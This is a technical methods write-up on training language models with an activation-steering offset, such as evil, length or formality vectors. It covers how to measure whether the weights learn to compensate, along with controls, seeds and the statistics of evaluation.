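Comparing the two fine-tuned models with the vector off shows how the offset changed the deployed model. In the subtraction case, the lengths are 120 and 200 words. Comparing the steered model with the original shows whether it overshot. The two comparisons agree here only because plain fine-tuning left the length unchanged.

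Another check is to compare the steered model with the vector on to the plain model with the vector off. The two should match if the steered model has fully adapted. Finally, the vector's effect within each model (80 words in every row) shows whether training changed how strongly the model responds to it.

### Start with self-generated data

On the model's own answers, the offset is almost the only thing that training can react to. Let p be the original model's probabilities for an answer and q those of the model in training. If the answers are samples from p, the expected loss is

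expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the original model's answers, which training can't change. Without an offset, q equals p at the first step, so the KL divergence is zero, the expected loss is at its minimum and the average gradient is zero. With the offset, q differs from p, and training can lower the expected loss only by moving the steered model's predictions back toward the original model's.

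In the length example, the offset makes the model assign too little probability to the token that ends each answer. Weight changes that raise this probability would lower the loss, and their effect would remain after the offset is removed.

The equation holds only if the team samples at temperature 1 (from the model's unmodified probabilities), keeps every answer, uses the same system prompt in sampling and training, and computes the loss on the answers alone. In their main runs, Grant and colleagues also compute the loss on the user's questions, which the model did not write. When they left the questions out, the evil score after steered training barely changed (33.9 instead of 33.3), but those data teach the trait strongly, and on neutral data even a small effect from the questions could matter. One pass over the data is also safer than three, because with three the model could start to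 memorise particular answers.

The second stage uses data that call for the trait. The team can instruct the model to be thorough, collect its answers and train on those answers without the instruction, as Grant and colleagues did for optimism. Before training, the team can measure the loss at several coefficients to find the one that fits these data best, then train with coefficients below, at and above that value. By the s − ε formula, only the runs above that value should overshoot.

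### How to calculate the compensation coefficient

The compensation coefficient expresses the result as a fraction of the offset:

C = (p_plain − p_offset) / (ε|v|)

Here p_plain and p_offset are the two fine-tuned models' average projections on v, meaning how far the residual stream lies along v at the layer where the offset is added. Both are measured without adding the offset. The denominator is the offset's length.

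Suppose that the offset is 10 units long. Relative to the original model, plain fine-tuning moves the projection to +5 and training with the offset moves it to −3. Then

C = (5 − (−3)) / 10 = 0.8

The weights cancel 80% of the offset. Without the vector, the steered model's projection is −3, so its activations have overshot the original model's. Restoring the vector adds 10 and brings the projection to +7, which is 2 units above plain fine-tuning. Those 2 units are the 20% of the offset that the weights did not cancel.

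In Grant and colleagues' main experiment, the corresponding projections are +5.7 and −7.0, a gap of 12.7 units. To compare results across traits and models, we have to convert this gap to a coefficient by dividing it by the offset's length, which is twice the length of the evil vector in that run.

This measurement detects only what the layers before the injection have learned. A similar one works at later layers. Let d be the average change that the offset causes at a later layer of the plainly fine-tuned model, and let h_plain and h_offset be the two models' average activations there without the vector. The coefficient at that layer is

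C = ⟨h_plain − h_offset, d⟩ / |d|²

At the injection layer, d is εv and the two formulas agree.

A low activation coefficient doesn't rule out compensation. Glass and colleagues calculate a related quantity, a vector recovery ratio, for their weight edits, and it stayed below 0.02 in every condition, even where much of the suppressed behaviour returned. The team should therefore also calculate the coefficient from behaviour. In the table above, subtraction shortens the output by 80 words and adding the vector to the plain model lengthens it by 80, so the behavioural coefficient is 80/80 = 1. If this is high while the activation coefficient is near zero at every layer, the model compensates by some means other than an activation shift along the offset.

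### Measure both models on the same text

Activations depend on the text as well as on the weights. If the steered model writes shorter answers, its activations will differ from the plain model's partly because the text differs. Comparing each model on its own answers would mix the effect of the text with the effect of the weights.

A student project at Stanford shows how to separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the text. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for answers that a judge considered sycophantic. The trained model's answers lay 0.29 units further along the sycophancy vector than the original model's answers. When the original model processed the trained model's answers, the shift was 0.32 units. The text therefore accounted for 0.32 units of the shift and the new weights for about −0.03.

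In an offset experiment, both fine-tuned models should process the same set of answers, which neither of them wrote. Grant and colleagues did this by running all their models on the same training examples, so different wording can't explain the gap of 12.7 units. But those examples are all evil answers. Running the models on ordinary texts too would show whether the shift is about the same on both kinds of text, as it should be if the weights have learned to produce a constant −εv.

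### What each explanation predicts

The table compares no compensation with the pure forms of subtraction, insensitivity and gating. Columns two to five describe training on data that call for the trait.

| Explanation | Behaviour, vector off | Behaviour, vector restored | Test coefficient from −ε to 2ε | Activations before the injection | Self-generated data, vector off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
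| No compensation | As after plain fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning plus the vector's full effect | Same curve as the plain model | As after plain fine-tuning | Same as the original |
| Subtraction | Less of the trait than after plain fine-tuning | As after plain fine-tuning without the vector | The plain model's curve, moved right by ε | Lower along v, if earlier layers do the subtracting | Overshoot |
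| Insensitivity | As after plain fine-tuning | As after plain fine-tuning without the vector | Flat | As after plain fine-tuning | Little change |
| Gating | Close to the original | As after plain fine-tuning without the vector | The original's curve at first, then a jump as the gate opens | Close to the original | Same as the original |

Restoring the vector at its training strength can't distinguish between subtraction, insensitivity and gating, so the team needs to test other coefficients, including negative ones. The next table shows why, using the one-number model with self-generated data and ε = 1. In this example, the gate opens at 0.75 and subtracts 1.

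| Test coefficient | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtraction | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Insensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gating | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last three rows are all zero at a coefficient of 1, but they all differ at 0.5. A real gate could open at any strength, so the team should test several coefficients between 0 and ε.

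Real models will probably mix these solutions, and fitting a straight line can measure part of the mixture. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) fits a line to each prompt's scores against the steering coefficient and uses the slope as the size of the effect. In a test for compensation, a lower intercept than the plain model's suggests subtraction, and a flatter slope suggests insensitivity. In the earlier example with a gain, the mixed solution would give an intercept of −0.4 and a slope of 0.2.

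A fitted line would hide the jump that a gate produces, so the team should also look at the individual points. A correction that grows in proportion to the test coefficient flattens the slope just as partial insensitivity does, so the team can't distinguish the two from behaviour alone.

The model must remain coherent at the strongest test doses. In the Stanford project, a coefficient of 2 raised the sycophancy score from 4 to 90, but the model lost coherence beyond about 3. Training that model at ε = 2 would require a test at 4, which is above that limit. Training at ε = 1 allows tests up to 2.

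### Choosing the trait and checking the vector

Measured length can still be capped if the software cuts answers off. Grant and colleagues stop generation at 500 tokens, which is fine for judging evil but would hide differences in length between long answers. The questions also need to leave room for length to vary, because, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* points out, an effect is visible only where the behaviour has an opportunity to appear. A request to explain inflation can produce two sentences or two pages, but a question about the capital of France leaves little room for a shorter answer.

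Formality would be a good second trait, since a neutral answer can become more formal or more casual. Scoring it probably requires a judge, and absolute scores vary between judges. When Grant and colleagues rescored their answers with a second model, its averages differed from the first judge's by up to 31.9 points for models with intermediate scores, but it never significantly reversed any of the 5,005 differences the first judge had found. A judge is therefore more reliable for determining which model is more formal than for calculating a compensation coefficient, which depends on the sizes of the differences.

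Before training, researchers also need to check that the vector induces the intended trait. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a poor vector for a lack of compensation. Grant and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for 1,000 evil answers and got none, because it nearly always refused. The resulting vector separated refusals from ordinary answers, and training with it did not protect against the evil trait. A vector computed from another model's evil answers did induce the trait.

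Reasoning before answering may also hide the effects of training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on mixtures of good and harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same as after training on good advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. An offset experiment should therefore use a model without a reasoning phase, or test a reasoning model with reasoning on and off.

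### Controls

Several random vectors of the same length as v can serve as controls to test whether any large disturbance would change the behaviour. A single one isn't enough, since its direction could happen to matter. The weights may well learn to cancel a random vector too. Grant and colleagues found that, even before training, a random vector produced a gradient pushing back along its own direction. Compensation should therefore be measured along both the random vector and v. If the weights compensate for the random vector, the measurement along it should be large, while the measurement along v and the change in length should be small. A vector for an unrelated trait, scaled to the same length, tests whether any meaningful direction would have the same effect.

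Training one model with +ε and another with −ε separates learned subtraction of the offset from general damage. The effect of subtraction should reverse when the sign does, while some other effects, such as the rescaling by normalisation, are the same for both signs. Suppose the plain model writes 200 words, the model trained with +ε writes 125, and the model trained with −ε writes 265. The changes are −75 and +65. The part that reverses with the sign is half their difference, −70, and the part common to both signs is their average, −5.

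Freezing some layers during training shows where the correction can form. One version of the experiment trains only layers before the injection, which can only subtract the offset in advance. The other trains only layers after the injection, which can also learn insensitivity to the offset or gating. Both versions should train the same number of layers so that the comparison is fair. In a 28-layer model steered after layer 20, these could be layers 13–20 and 21–28.

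Saving checkpoints during training takes little extra effort and shows when the change happens. Grant and colleagues save one every 50 updates. A model that learns to cancel the offset should, when tested without it, move away from the trait early in training and then level off as the error disappears. A trait score that jumps around or keeps falling while the loss rises would suggest damage to the model instead.

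Each condition also needs several training runs. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that single runs, a coarse sweep and missing confidence intervals limit what they can conclude about the shape of their curves. Repeating a run with the same random seed doesn't help. When Grant and colleagues repeated six runs this way, every answer was identical. A new seed should change the order of the data and LoRA's starting values. The plain and steered runs should use the same seeds, so that these differences cancel in the comparison.

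A reasonable first experiment has 16 conditions:

- five coefficients from −1 to 1 on self-generated data
- two random vectors and one vector for an unrelated trait
- four runs with frozen layers, two with the offset and two without
- four coefficients from 0 to 1.5 on data that call for the trait

With five seeds each, this makes 80 runs. Grant and colleagues used about 150 GPU-hours for roughly 450 runs, including evaluation, so 80 similar runs would take about 27 GPU-hours. Testing each model at many coefficients would add to that total.

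### How many questions are enough?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team scores formality from 0 to 100 on 20 questions. Within each model, the average scores for different questions have a standard deviation of 20 points, because some questions invite formal answers and others don't. If the team treats the two models' results as unrelated, the standard error of the difference between them is

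√(20²/20 + 20²/20) = 6.3 points

But both models answer the same questions. The team can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, which removes the part that depends on the question alone. If these differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is

8/√20 = 1.8 points

A 5-point drop is less than one standard error in the first analysis and almost three in the second, although both use the same answers. The gain in precision depends on how strongly the two models' scores correlate across questions. This example implies a correlation of 0.92. If the correlation were 0.5, the standard error in the second analysis would be 4.5 points, and the drop would be inconclusive.

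Ten answers to each of 20 questions are not 200 independent observations, because answers to the same question share whatever is unusual about that question. Suppose the average scores for different questions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and answers to the same question also have a standard deviation of 20 points around their average. Treating all 200 answers as independent gives one model's average score a standard error of about 2.0 points. The correct value is √(20²/20 + 20²/200) ≈ 4.7 points, so the 200 answers give only as much precision as about 36 independent ones. Even unlimited answers per question would reduce the standard error only to about 4.5 points.

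This error can be large. Correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations. Kaplan avoids the problem by treating all six paraphrases of a question as one unit.

For this reason, the overshoot in optimism is worth rechecking. Grant and colleagues calculate their error bars over all 200 answers, although they pair by question in some other tests. With ten answers per question, the correct standard error could be at most about √10, or 3.2, times as large. At that size, the 10-point fall in optimism would be only about two standard errors. Pairing by question would probably strengthen the result again, and new seeds would show whether it depends on one training run.

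Sampling more answers to each question still helps when most of the noise comes from random variation between answers. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 percentage points for a paired comparison, or 1–2 points after averaging over repeated answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using next-token probabilities where possible, which removes the noise from sampling answers. For length, the team could compare the probability of ending the answer at fixed points in the same text.

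Variation between training runs adds to this error. If the plain–steered difference varies by 4 points from seed to seed, a single pair of runs has a total standard error of about 4.4 points, even with the paired analysis. Using five pairs reduces it to about 2.5 points.

The team should first check the test on cases where they know the answer. Kaplan compares two independent sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, then applies changes of known strength to find the smallest shift the test can detect. Here the known change could be a quarter of the offset, subtracted from the original model's activations at inference. These checks also make a null result informative. If the full offset moves formality by 40 points and the measured difference is 0 ± 4, compensation of more than about 10% is unlikely, at least in that behaviour.

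### Which results would refute each explanation?

- **No compensation** is wrong if training with the offset on self-generated data moves the deployed model away from the trait, reversing the sign of the offset reverses the movement, and random vectors don't have the same effect.
- **Subtraction** is wrong as the main explanation if the steered and plain models behave alike with the vector off, within a margin that the team set in advance, while the steered model has clearly adapted to the vector when it is on. A small activation coefficient alone wouldn't refute it, because later layers might do the subtracting.
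- **Insensitivity** is wrong if the steered model's scores rise as steeply with the test coefficient as the plain model's do. A lower score with the vector off wouldn't refute it, since a model can subtract part of an offset and ignore the rest.
- **Gating** is wrong if the two models' curves stay parallel across closely spaced coefficients from 0 to ε, with the steered model's curve lower throughout. If the curves are parallel only at 0 and ε, a gate could still open and close in between, though training gives the model no reason to learn one.
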